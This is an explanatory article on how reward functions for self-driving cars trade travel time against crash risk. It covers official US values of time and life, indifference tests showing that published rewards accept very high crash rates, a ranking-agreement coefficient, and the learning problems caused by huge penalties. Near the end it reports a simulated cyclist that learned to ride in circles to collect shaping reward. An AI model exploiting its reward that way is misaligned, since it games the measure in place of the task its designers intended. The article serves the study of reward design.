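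Official prices for comfort exist, but mostly for things like better stations and cycle paths. A designer can get a rough price for harsh braking by asking passengers how much extra travel time they would accept to avoid it. A passenger who would accept two extra minutes values the smoother ride at about 73 cents.

### The death risk that one saved minute justifies

USDOT's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* includes the value of a statistical life and the value of travel time among the values the department uses to analyse new rules. A rule that makes travel safer can also make it slower, so the department, like the designer of a self-driving car, has to compare lives saved with time lost.

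In one of its teaching examples, USDOT imagines a railway crossing that holds up 1,000 cars a day for two minutes each and has seen seven deaths in ten years. Separating the road from the railway would save drivers' time worth 2/60 × 1,000 × $21.80 × 1.52 × 365, or $403,155 a year, which is about the value of preventing one death every 34 years. It would also prevent 0.7 deaths a year, at $13.7 million each, which is worth $9.59 million. Safety therefore makes up 96 percent of the benefit.

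The official American values for an hour of one person's time ($21.80) and for a life ($13.7 million) both use 2024 as their base year. Mixing years or countries would distort the ratio. A minute is worth $21.80 ÷ 60, or about 36 cents, and dividing that by $13.7 million gives 0.0000000265. By these official values, saving one person one minute justifies an added death risk of about 1 in 38 million, if nothing else changes.

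| What the car saves | Value | Death risk of equal value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 seconds, one passenger | $0.048 | 1 in 283 million |
| 1 minute, one passenger | $0.36 | 1 in 38 million |
| 1 minute, one passenger between cities | $0.47 | 1 in 29 million |
| 1 minute, average car | $0.55 | 1 in 25 million |
| 8 seconds, average car with ten more behind it | $0.81 | 1 in 17 million |
| A missed train and an hour's wait | $43.60 | 1 in 314,000 |

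The ratio has changed slowly. About ten years earlier, the department valued an hour of travel time at $13.30 and a statistical life at $9.4 million, so saving a minute was worth as much as avoiding a 1 in 42 million risk of death. At today's values, one statistical life is worth about 628,000 hours, or 72 years, of uninterrupted travel.

No passenger would notice a risk of 1 in 38 million, but a fleet takes it many times. If cars saved a minute per trip at this risk, a billion trips would save 16.7 million hours, worth $363 million, and kill about 27 people. Under the official values, this breaks even. Anyone who finds it unacceptable disagrees either with the values or with adding lives and minutes together. Changing the values would address only the first objection.

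### An illustration with speed

Speed is the plainest case of time traded against accidents, and a small model shows how much the value of an accident matters. Let v be the speed in km/h and T the value of an hour. A kilometre takes 1/v hours, so the time it takes costs T/v. Let the expected accident cost per kilometre be k·vⁿ. The number n says how steeply accident costs rise with speed, and k sets their size, so doubling the value placed on accidents doubles k. The total cost per kilometre is

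C(v) = T/v + k·vⁿ

At the best speed, going slightly faster saves exactly as much time cost as it adds in accident cost. Setting the slope to zero gives −T/v² + n·k·vⁿ⁻¹ = 0, and therefore

best v = (T / (n·k))^(1/(n+1))

A common choice for n comes from the Swedish road-safety researcher Göran Nilsson. In his power model, fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average traffic speed, so a 5 percent increase in speed would mean about 22 percent more fatal crashes. The total number of injury crashes rises more slowly, roughly with the square of speed.

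Suppose that T is $21.80 and that k happens to make 100 km/h the best speed. Each kilometre then costs 21.8 cents in time and about 5.5 cents in expected accidents. (At the best speed the accident cost is always 1/n of the time cost.) If the designer changes only the value placed on accidents, the best speed changes as follows:

| Value placed on accidents | Best speed, n = 4 | Accidents per km, n = 4 | Best speed, n = 2 |
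| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 115 km/h | 74% more | 126 km/h |
| As assumed | 100 km/h | – | 100 km/h |
| Double | 87 km/h | 43% fewer | 79 km/h |
| Ten times | 63 km/h | 84% fewer | 46 km/h |
| A hundred times | 40 km/h | 97% fewer | 22 km/h |

With n = 4, doubling the value placed on accidents lowers the best speed by only 13 percent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 37 percent. This is somewhat reassuring for a designer who doubts the official figure, because the roughly fivefold gap between the American and British values of a life would change the best speed by less than a third.

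Suppose the designer sets the value of an accident at half the correct figure, and the car drives at 115 km/h as a result. Accidents rise by 74 percent, but the total cost per kilometre, calculated with the correct values, rises by only 4.5 percent because the faster trip saves time. A designer who looked only at the total would consider the mistake negligible, even though the additional victims would include people outside the car.

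The model is a teaching example and is not suitable for setting a real car's speed. Nilsson's rule applies to the average speed of all traffic on a road, so k·vⁿ leaves out the added danger of one car driving at 63 km/h among others at 100. A self-driving car reacts differently from a human driver, so its accident curve may be steeper or flatter. The formula also ignores speed limits.

### Whether a life should have a price

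The value of a statistical life is a price for small changes in risk, spread over many people. This partly answers the objection, which many people hold, that it is wrong to put a price on a life at all. The figure doesn't mean that it would be acceptable to kill someone for $14.2 million. People also don't use it when they know who is in danger. For example, rescuers keep digging for trapped miners even after the cost passes $14.2 million per miner.

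Leaving the price out also doesn't get rid of it, because any reward function that contains both delay and crashes sets an exchange rate between them. The left-turning car lost 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 for a crash. At $21.80 an hour, a second is worth 0.6 cents, so the designer priced a crash at about $6. Even the 10-million-point penalty, which made the car wait far longer, treats a crash as a loss of about $61,000, between the values of a minor and a moderate injury. The designers of such rewards never had to write these prices down, and would probably have changed them if they had.

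A car that trades time against safety must put some value on accidents relative to lost time, but this doesn't mean that people's willingness to pay is the right source for that value, or that the trade is always acceptable. Giving safety strict priority avoids the trade, but then the car's best policy is to stay parked.

The case of the miners also raises a more technical problem. An ordinary expected return treats a one-in-a-million risk to each of a million people the same as the certain death of one person, because both come to one expected death. If certain or nearly certain deaths should count for more, the penalty per unit of risk has to rise with the probability of death. A penalty that applies only when a crash happens can't do this, because its average is always proportional to the crash probability. The designer would need to penalise the estimated risk at each step, with a penalty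 that grows faster than the risk, and the result would depend on how well the car estimates that risk.

### The trolley problem and ordinary driving

Much public discussion of these questions starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for self-driving cars, a child runs into the road and the car must either hit the child or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger.

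Roff argues that the trolley problem is a poor model of how a learning car decides. The bystander makes one choice and knows what will follow, whereas the car makes a long series of choices with incomplete information, since its sensors have a limited range and other vehicles block the view. Engineers describe this as a partially observed Markov decision process. The car keeps a set of probabilities for what the situation might be, updates them with each new observation, and acts to maximise its expected reward. To teach it an answer to the trolley problem, engineers would have to choose the answer themselves, since it can't be derived mathematically, then put it in the reward and run variations of the case hundreds or thousands of times. Roff would rather question engineers about the objectives they give the car and how they trade them off against each other.

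Risk management, the approach that safety engineers use for reactors and floods, fits such a car better. It compares the expected costs of the available actions, as in the left-turn example. Suppose the car is 90 percent sure that a pedestrian is standing at the kerb ahead, and thinks that a pedestrian there would step out 70 percent of the time. It is 98 percent sure that the lane beside it is clear. With invented values of $1 million for hitting her, $100,000 for a collision in the next lane and $50,000 for being hit from behind, three options compare like this:

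- Driving on has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.7 × $1,000,000, or $630,000.
- Changing lanes has an expected cost of 0.02 × $100,000, or $2,000.
- Braking early costs 5 seconds, worth 3 cents, and carries perhaps a 1-in-10,000 chance of being hit from behind, worth $5.

The car brakes. Braking is the best option even if the designer's values are wrong by a factor of 100, yet a trolley problem would have excluded it. Lost time hardly affects this result, but it matters at junctions and crossings where the probability of an accident is tiny and the car makes thousands of choices a day. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar case for studying mundane driving, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view or turning left across traffic, partly because of its scale. Unlike a human driver's habit at crossings, which affects one car, a software setting affects the whole fleet.

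The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes and then disagrees with, defends trolley problems as a way to isolate assumptions, such as whether the number of people harmed matters and whether killing is worse than letting die. He adds that programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to get the answer right. Trolley problems can also expose a bad rule quickly. If a car always minimises expected injury and must hit one of two motorcyclists, it will hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. The rule therefore puts riders at greater risk of being hit because they protected themselves.

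Roff's argument also counts against the money proposal. She thinks the values at stake in driving may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can express them all. Risk management does not settle that dispute, because it requires at least a ranking of the outcomes and usually a rate for trading one off against another.

### Who takes the risk and who saves the time

A total in dollars doesn't show who is harmed. A 2014 patent by Dolgov and Urmson, who then worked on Google's self-driving cars, describes a car in the middle lane with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other. It moves away from the truck, because a crash with the small car would do less damage. If a fleet prevents three injuries a year by doing this and causes one, the number of injuries falls by two, but the person injured is in a small car and never agreed to the exchange. People with low incomes are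 more likely to drive small, cheap cars, so over millions of miles the policy could move risk from richer people to poorer ones without anyone intending it.

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who works on risk, distinguishes between the people who are exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it, and those who decide about it. A taxi passenger is exposed but also benefits by arriving sooner, while a pedestrian at the kerb is only exposed. The company that sets the payoffs decides and benefits, and its managers may not be exposed at all.

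Willingness to pay can make the imbalance worse. Suppose a taxi company prices each passenger's time by that passenger's income. The car would accept a death risk of up to 1 in 38 million to save an average earner a minute, and up to 1 in 9.4 million to save a minute for someone who earns four times the average. The same pedestrian bears the risk in both cases. Using a national average for time avoids this result, but the official values still have a milder form of the problem. They value a minute on an intercity trip 29 percent more than a minute on a local one, so the car may impose 29 percent more risk on the people beside the road.

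A company that counts only its own costs and those of its customers will also undervalue harm to everyone else. USDOT cites estimates that 10 percent of crash costs are external for cars and light trucks, and 17 percent for large trucks. When a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian suffers nearly all the injury. The proposal by Knox and colleagues sums over all stakeholders, so it covers this harm in principle, but only if the designer includes people outside the car.

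Averages can be defended on the grounds that most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, so the risks and benefits even out. This defence is weaker for a child, or for anyone who lives beside a busy road and never uses the service. A designer could count harm to outsiders double, which would halve the risk that the car may impose on them to save a given amount of time. But the designer would then be setting a weight by hand, which pricing everything in money was meant to avoid.

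### Rules against weighing people by their features

USDOT uses the same value of a statistical life for everyone, but other agencies have tried to vary it. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026, citing legal and fairness problems, and returned to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

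The best-known rules for self-driving cars come from Germany, where an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published twenty of them in 2017. In an unavoidable accident, the rules forbid distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and they forbid offsetting victims against one another. They allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Germany wrote the ban on weighting lives by personal features into its road traffic law in 2021.

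Giving every life the same value may not be enough to satisfy the ban. The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans found that a 70-year-old is about three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in a similar crash. If the car estimates the ages of two pedestrians and uses them to predict injuries, the expected penalty for hitting the older one is higher, so the car would steer towards the younger one. To prevent this, the designer has to keep age out of the injury estimate as well as the value of a life, and accept a somewhat less accurate prediction of harm.

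The commission's rules conflict with the money proposal more directly over property. They require a car to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. The American values put a minor injury that is certain to happen at $43,000. An agent that adds everything up in dollars would choose that injury over wrecking an empty $100,000 truck, but the German rule requires it to hit the truck. Raising the value of a minor injury above $100,000 would fix this case, but no finite value satisfies the rule for every possible amount of property damage.

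## Turning values into reward numbers and testing the risk they accept

The official values are in dollars, but a learning algorithm needs points for each time step. A designer converts them by deciding how many dollars one point is worth and dividing every value by that amount.

In 2018, Isele and colleagues used a reward function to teach a driving agent to cross junctions. The car loses 0.01 points in every 0.2-second step, loses 10 points in a collision, and gains 1 point for reaching the other side. It therefore loses 0.05 points a second. The official value of time is $21.80 an hour, or 0.6 cents a second, which makes a point worth about 12 cents and the collision penalty worth $1.21. At that rate, the penalty should be 113 million points for a death valued at $13.7 million, 11.9 million for a serious injury, and 339,000 for a minor injury.

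Isele and colleagues tuned their reward values by trial and error instead of deriving them from dollar amounts. Knox and colleagues devised two tests that show how much risk an agent would accept under such values. Both tests need only the reward function and a few assumptions about the drive, so a designer can do them on paper before training anything.

### A parked car against a crash

People find it hard to score drives consistently, but they can often say which of two drives is better. If nearly everyone agrees, the drive they prefer should have the higher return. A single pair in the wrong order shows that the reward function has a flaw, which is serious if people strongly prefer the drive with the lower return.

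Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presume that any reasonable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. The comparison can be made for nine of the ten reward functions they studied closely, all from 2017 to 2020. In the tenth, a collision appears to be impossible. Seven of the nine give the car that crashes a higher return than the parked car.

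The reward function published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 is an example. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 0.00002 points for a crash that causes the maximum damage, and 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the opposite lane. On a 1-kilometre route at 60 km/h, the returns are:

- crash halfway, ending in the opposite lane: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 = 501;
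- parked: 0;
- completed drive: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003.

The deduction for damage equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Even a crash 3 metres from the start would score higher than staying parked. An agent with this reward function has no reason to seek out crashes, because a completed drive scores twice as much. But an agent that drives so badly that it crashes on every trip would still score higher than one that never sets off.

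The table shows the seven reward functions that fail the test. The last column, calculated under the same assumptions, gives the time a car needs at its normal speed to earn back the reward it loses in the crash.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Driving time that earns back the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town driving in CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 0.1 s |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | nothing to earn back |
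| Town driving after imitation learning, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 1.8 s |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 0.2 s |
| Motorway, 2019 | about 670 | 0 | 0.3 s |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 6.7 s |
| End-to-end town driving, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 0.1 s |

Most of these reward functions fail because the car earns points for speed or distance at every step, while a crash brings a one-time penalty worth at most a few seconds of driving. The racing game has no collision penalty, but Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge it by the standards of real roads.

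Their sums leave out the discount, but including it would not help. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the CARLA drive that ends in a crash still scores about 160 points, while the parked car scores 0. The penalty comes at the end of the drive, so the discount shrinks it more than the points the car earned on the way.

### The crash risk at which driving and parking score the same

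The other two reward functions rank the parked car above the crash. A designer can then ask how likely a crash has to be before staying parked scores better than driving.

The method comes from utility theory. Suppose outcome A is worse than B, and B is worse than C. Then there is some probability p at which a rational agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. Here B is staying parked, C is a completed drive, and A is a crash halfway. With G for the return, the agent is indifferent when

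G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

and therefore

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(completed) − G(crash))

Here p is the probability of arriving, so the crash risk is 1 − p. In the left-turn example, p was the probability of a crash.

Kilometres per collision are easier to compare with human driving. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) completed drives, and the drive that ends in the crash covers half the route. This gives

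km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

For the junction agent, Knox and colleagues assume a route of six lane widths, or about 20 metres, and a crossing time of 4 seconds. The returns are:

- completed: 20 steps × −0.01 + 1 = 0.8;
- crash halfway: 10 steps × −0.01 − 10 = −10.1;
- parked until the 20-second time limit: 100 steps × −0.01 = −1.

So p is 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or 0.8349, which puts the indifference point at a crash risk of 16.5 percent, about one crossing in six. The distance between crashes is then (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02, or 0.11 km, so a car that hit something every 110 metres would score as well as one that never moved.

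Isele and colleagues used a 60-second limit for junctions with a blocked view. A car that stays parked for the full 60 seconds loses 3 points, which raises the acceptable crash risk to 35 percent if nothing else changes. The acceptable crash risk is therefore twice as high at the junctions where the car can see least.

LeTS-Drive, which Cai and colleagues published in 2019, drives a car through a crowd. The system loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second and another 0.1 whenever it accelerates or brakes. If it hits a pedestrian or obstacle, it loses 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points, where v is the speed in metres per second. On average, the car takes 29.6 seconds to cover a route of about 40 metres and changes speed 18.2 times. Its average speed is therefore 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace.

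- Completed: −29.6 − 1.82 = −31.42.
- Crash halfway: −14.8 − 0.91 − 1,000 × (1.35² + 0.5), or about −2,342.
- Parked until the 120-second time limit: −120.

This gives p = 0.9617, a crash risk of about 1 in 26, and 1.02 km per collision. (The journal version by Knox and colleagues prints −515.71 for the crash, which is what the formula gives at a speed of zero. Their printed p follows only from −2,342, so the slip does not affect the result.)

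The collision penalty in LeTS-Drive is more than 200 times the junction agent's, but its required distance between collisions is only about nine times as long. This is partly because a parked car in LeTS-Drive loses so many points that even a risky drive scores better than staying parked.

### Comparison with human drivers

Knox and colleagues compare these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. Drivers aged 50 to 60 go the furthest between collisions of any age group, and those aged 16 and 17 go the shortest distance. They also roughly estimate the distance for a drunk driver of 16 or 17, using a study that found 37 times the crash risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more.

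None of the nine reward functions requires a car to drive as safely as a drunk teenager. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive, accepts a car that crashes 2,000 times as often, or once every 1.02 km. This implies that a drunk teenager has roughly one collision per 2,000 km, compared with roughly one per 75,000 km for a sober teenager.

The teenagers give very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts, since it lets 16-year-olds drive but bans drunk driving. The comparison somewhat favours the human drivers, because they do not report every bump to the police, whereas a simulator counts them all. Human averages also include long stretches of easy road, which are much safer per kilometre than junctions or crowds. But these differences would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 2,000.

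### Solving for the penalty

A designer can also run the indifference test backwards, starting with an acceptable collision rate and working out the penalty. If the penalty is large, the equation simplifies to

penalty ≈ (G(completed) − G(parked)) × target km per collision ÷ route length

Suppose the junction agent should have at most one collision per 500,000 km, six to seven times the distance implied for the sober teenager. At 20 metres per crossing, that is one collision per 25 million crossings. Each completed crossing scores 1.8 points more than staying parked, so the collision penalty must cancel out 25 million × 1.8 = 45 million points. This means changing it from −10 points to −45 million points.

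For LeTS-Drive, the same target requires a penalty of about 1.1 billion points. For a 10-kilometre trip that scored 1.8 points more than staying parked, a penalty of 90,000 would be enough, because a car meeting the target would complete only 50,000 trips per collision. A designer therefore can't apply a collision penalty from a junction exercise to whole trips without checking how many more points each drive scores than staying parked.

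At 12 cents a point, a penalty of 45 million values a collision at about $5.5 million, between a severe and a critical injury. A designer can also start from the official values and see what collision rate they imply for the junction agent:

| What every collision causes | Value in 2024 dollars | Penalty in points | Km per collision at the indifference point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A minor injury | $41,100 | 339,000 | 3,800 |
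| A serious injury | $1.44 million | 11.9 million | 132,000 |
| A death | $13.7 million | 113 million | 1.26 million |

By these figures, driving would be worthwhile even with a minor injury every 3,800 km, a far worse record than the sober teenager's. This is partly because of the official value of an injury and partly because the reward function sets a high value on the trip. A completed crossing is worth 1.8 points, or 22 cents, more than staying parked, which comes to about $11 per kilometre. Few passengers would pay that much for an ordinary drive, so the designer has to set the value of the trip as carefully as the value of the harm.

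Large penalties can also make learning harder, since an agent that crashes often at first may learn never to set off.

### Assumptions that change the result

The parked car loses 1 point at the junction because of the 20-second time limit. If a passenger could cancel the trip without penalty, the parked car would score 0 and the required distance would rise from 0.11 to 0.26 km per collision. In LeTS-Drive, a perfect drive scores −31.42, so if a parked car scored 0, never leaving would be the highest-scoring choice.

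The 2020 reward function for town driving with a separate motion planner is even more sensitive. The parked car's −3,711 consists mainly of about −6,000 for missing a desired speed of 60 km/h and +2,700 for keeping its distance from other vehicles. But the agent can lower the desired speed by a fixed percentage at a time. If it lowers the desired speed almost to zero, the parked car scores about +2,290, and a completed drive scores only 550. Depending on the desired speed, this reward function ranks either a crash above parking or parking above arriving, although Knox and colleagues expected that other assumptions would not change their qualitative results.

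**Short, risky routes.** Kilometres per collision makes most sense as a measure for whole trips. Junctions are among the riskiest parts of a drive, and the test treats the junction agent as if it crossed one every 20 metres. If it instead crossed one every 2 km and never crashed in between, its 5.6 crossings per collision would mean about 11 km per collision, which is still very far below any human figure.

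The test uses one kind of crash, but real collisions range from scratches to deaths. In LeTS-Drive, the penalty rises with speed. If the speed increases from 1.35 to 10 metres per second and the other terms stay the same, the required distance per collision rises from 1 km to 45 km. A designer can replace G(crash) with an average over the severities the car is likely to cause. But a single target for all collisions doesn't limit how many of them can be fatal, so it makes sense to run the test separately for deaths.

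The indifference point is the worst driving that still scores as well as staying parked. A trained car may do much better, because it also loses points for every avoidable crash. At the junction, for example, waiting 8 seconds for a safe gap loses the car 0.4 points, and a crash scores 10.9 points less than a completed crossing. A car that can wait will therefore go only if the crash risk is below 0.4 ÷ 10.9, or about 1 in 27, although it would accept about 1 in 6 if the alternative were never to cross. With a crash penalty of 45 million, the risk it would accept to save 8 seconds falls to about 1 in 112 million.

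### Two reward functions from 2026

Distelzweig and colleagues list the coefficients of the two fixed reward functions they used for self-play. Both give 1 point for reaching the goal and about 0 for staying parked. A collision subtracts 0.5 + 0.1v points in the simple version and 3 + 0.1v in the complex one, where v is again the speed in metres per second. The complex version's other terms are too small to matter much here.

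At 10 metres per second, the penalty is 1.5 points in the simple version and 4 in the complex one, so the equation gives crash risks of 40 and 20 percent. If each route is 100 metres long, that is one collision every 200 metres for the simple version and every 450 metres for the complex one. Most routes in the recorded scenes appear to be shorter than 100 metres, which would reduce both distances. The test also shows that the "cautious" and "normal" drivers have the same collision penalty and differ in other weights, such as those for comfort and staying in lane. The "aggressive" driver has a much smaller collision penalty.

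The preference-order test also works for evaluation scores. In the benchmark that Distelzweig and colleagues built, a planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision or fails to reach the goal, so a car that stays parked ties with one that crashes. If a planner would otherwise not arrive in time, taking a gap with a 90 percent chance of a crash cannot lower its score.

In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) trained a planner on recorded driving and ran it on a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track. Their reward function scores 3.2-second stretches of driving. A stretch scores −5 if there is a collision or the vehicle is more than half a metre off the drivable area. Any other stretch earns points for progress at each of its 32 steps, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

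If a step at the speed limit earns up to 1 point, as the formula suggests, a clean stretch earns up to 27.5 points. A crash in the next stretch subtracts 3.6 points after discounting (5 × 0.725). The vehicle can end up with about 24 points, compared with 0 for staying parked, so the reward function fails the preference-order test.

Yet the planner scored higher than all the others in the team's main comparison on nuPlan, a standard driving benchmark. The reward function also discourages crashes by cutting off future rewards, which could be worth up to 100 points. Other parts of the training keep the planner close to recorded human driving. A reward function that fails the test can therefore still help produce a good driver, but the caution must come from something other than the collision penalty. If a team later relied on the reward alone, for example by weakening the imitation terms, that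 caution could disappear.

### Comparing whole rankings of drives

Neither test measures how well a reward function matches people's preferences overall. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Knox, 2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure this.

A stakeholder, such as a safety engineer, first ranks a set of drives from best to worst, or says which is better in each of several pairs. The designer then calculates the return of each drive and compares the two rankings pair by pair. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

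coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only in the stakeholder's ranking. The coefficient is 1 when the rankings fully agree and −1 when they fully disagree. If there are no ties, it equals the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree.

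The set can include gambles as well as single drives. In an example by Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. They add a gamble with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash, which has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. The reward function ranks the gamble above the parked car, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Setting the crash return below −90 would move the gamble below the parked car and raise the coefficient to 1.

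The coefficient weights every pair equally, which is a weakness where safety is concerned. The 2017 CARLA rewards rank the same four options as success, gamble, crash, parked. Four of the six pairs agree with the person's ranking, so the coefficient is 0.33. That looks like mild agreement, even though the reward function scores a guaranteed crash above staying parked. In a larger set, one mistake may barely lower the coefficient. Twelve drives make 66 pairs, and a reward function that got only one of them wrong would have a coefficient of 0.97, whether that pair involved a fatal crash or a slightly bumpy ride. A designer should therefore check the critical pairs separately.

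Rescaling all the rewards doesn't affect the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that one family of shaping rewards leaves it unchanged, provided that the drives in each pair start from the same distribution of situations. In this family, each state has a score, and the agent receives the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one. Over an endless drive, all the scores cancel except that of the starting state. The proofs assume that drives never end. If drives differ in length, adding a constant to the reward at every step can still change the ranking, as it did at the junction.

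The result also depends on which drives the stakeholder ranks. If they are all calm motorway trips, the coefficient can't reveal a mistake about junctions. The team suggests collecting varied behaviour, for instance from agents partly trained with different reward functions. In their test task, the coefficients from 12 drives correlated highly with those from 1,200.

### Whether the coefficient helps designers

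Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid world in which an agent looks for food and water, can't eat while it is thirsty, and should spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants saw pairs of reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 runs, and chose the one in each pair that they thought matched the ranking better. Each participant did this under three conditions: with no further help, with the coefficient, and with the coefficient plus a chart comparing the rankings.

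The team trained several kinds of agent on each reward function to find out which was better. Participants chose the better one 65 percent of the time without help, 93 percent with the coefficient, and 95 percent with both the coefficient and the chart. Without help, 55 percent did no better than guessing. Participants' average rating of mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient. They also took about half as long, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times exclude the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

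The size of the improvement is less surprising given how the team made the ranking. Rather than ask a human expert, the team generated it from the time the agent spent without hunger. They later used the same measure to decide which reward function was better, so the coefficient gave participants a summary of the answer. A real stakeholder's ranking would contain mistakes and might leave out something important.

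A follow-up removed some of these advantages. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Everyone could check the returns of both landings in each pair after every change to the weights. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient.

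The team then trained agents with each participant's final weights and counted how often the agents touched down on the landing pad. They did so 63 percent of the time on average for the group with the coefficient and 20 percent for the group without it. Participants with the coefficient also reported 30 percent less workload, though they changed the weights only slightly less often, 44 times on average compared with 50 in the other group.

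With groups this small, one person can change the result a lot. The standard error for the group without the coefficient was also 20 percentage points, which is what one perfect result and four complete failures would give. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042). Still, the two groups had almost the same information, so the result suggests that the coefficient, a single number, helped people use information they already had.

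Neither group of practitioners worked on driving, and neither task involved accidents as rare as those on the road. Using rankings to decide how much risk a car may take would require a stakeholder to compare staying parked with a gamble such as one crash in 25 million crossings. No video clip can show that gamble, and few people could rank it. For risks this small, the designer still has to choose a target and solve for the penalty.

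## Making rare accidents learnable

For the junction agent of 2018, a target of one collision in 25 million crossings led to a collision penalty of 45 million points. The agent has to learn the effect of that penalty from drives that almost never include a collision. Even with the right penalty, the car can therefore drive badly or never set off.

### Why a large penalty makes returns noisy

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, illustrate the problem using the example of a car learning to overtake. An attempt returns −r if it ends in an accident. Otherwise it returns between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past and how smoothly. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the expected return by p × r.

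Suppose the designer wants at most one accident in a billion attempts. With a penalty of 1 million, accidents at that rate lower the expected return by 0.001. A policy with ten times the risk loses 0.01, which it can easily recover by overtaking successfully a little more often. For accidents to outweigh everything else, the target accident rate p times the penalty r has to be well above 1, so r has to be far larger than 1/p, which here is a billion. A penalty of 10 billion makes p × r equal to 10.

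The variance measures how widely the returns scatter around their average:

Var[R] = E[R²] − (E[R])²

Accidents alone contribute p × r² to the average squared return, and the other drives can't reduce it, because squares are never negative. The average return itself is at most p × r + (1 − p) away from zero, since a drive without an accident returns at most 1 in either direction. Therefore

Var[R] ≥ p × r² − (p × r + 1 − p)²

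With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, the first term is 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰, or 10¹¹. The second is about 11², or 121, which is negligible. The variance is therefore about 100 billion and the standard deviation about 316,000 points, in a task where a perfect overtake earns 1 point.

Averaging over many drives reduces this noise slowly. The standard error of the average is 316,000 divided by the square root of the number of drives, so it takes 100 billion drives, with about 100 accidents among them, to estimate the 10-point loss from accidents to within about 1 point. Accidents happen once per billion drives on average, and a sample of a billion drives has a 37 percent chance of containing none.

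Simulators can now produce a billion short drives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested their ideas on a merging manoeuvre that covers about 400 metres, so a billion attempts come to 400 million km, a quarter of the distance driven in a full Gigaflow training run. But an agent that already met the target would have only about four accidents in a full Gigaflow run, which gives it very little to learn from.

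The noise matters for policy-gradient methods, the kind that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, because these methods change the probability of every action in a drive by an amount proportional to the return. One accident has ten billion times the effect of a perfect overtake, and it makes all the actions in that drive less likely, including the sensible ones. Engineers usually reduce such noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, from each return. The team argues that the baseline would be noisy too, because the algorithm has to estimate it from the same drives. They keep safety out of the learned part of the system and enforce it with hard rules.

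### An unskilled agent learns to stay parked

A beginner has the opposite problem, because it crashes often. If the junction agent crashes on one crossing in ten, a penalty of 45 million points makes it lose about 4.5 million points per crossing on average, while a parked car loses 1 point. Staying parked is the right choice for a driver this bad, but a parked car never gets better at driving. Knox and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a policy that scores better than any similar policy, although a less similar one would score much higher.

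A car can also learn to stay still because its reward gives it nothing for driving. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in the CARLA simulator with a reward from earlier research that gives −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. On ten test routes, the agent moved 1.5 metres on average and never reached a destination. More training would not have helped, because a perfect driver scores 0 under this reward, the same as a parked car.

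One remedy is to start with a policy that can already drive, such as one that imitates recorded human drivers. The fine-tuned planners that companies now use start this way. However, the designer needs the recordings, and ordinary ones contain few dangerous moments. Most other remedies change the rewards or the drives the agent practises on.

### Extra rewards for good habits

Reward shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change what the agent learns.

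In the best-known failure, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal, and rewarded it for moving towards the goal without deducting anything for moving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the start, because it earned points on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

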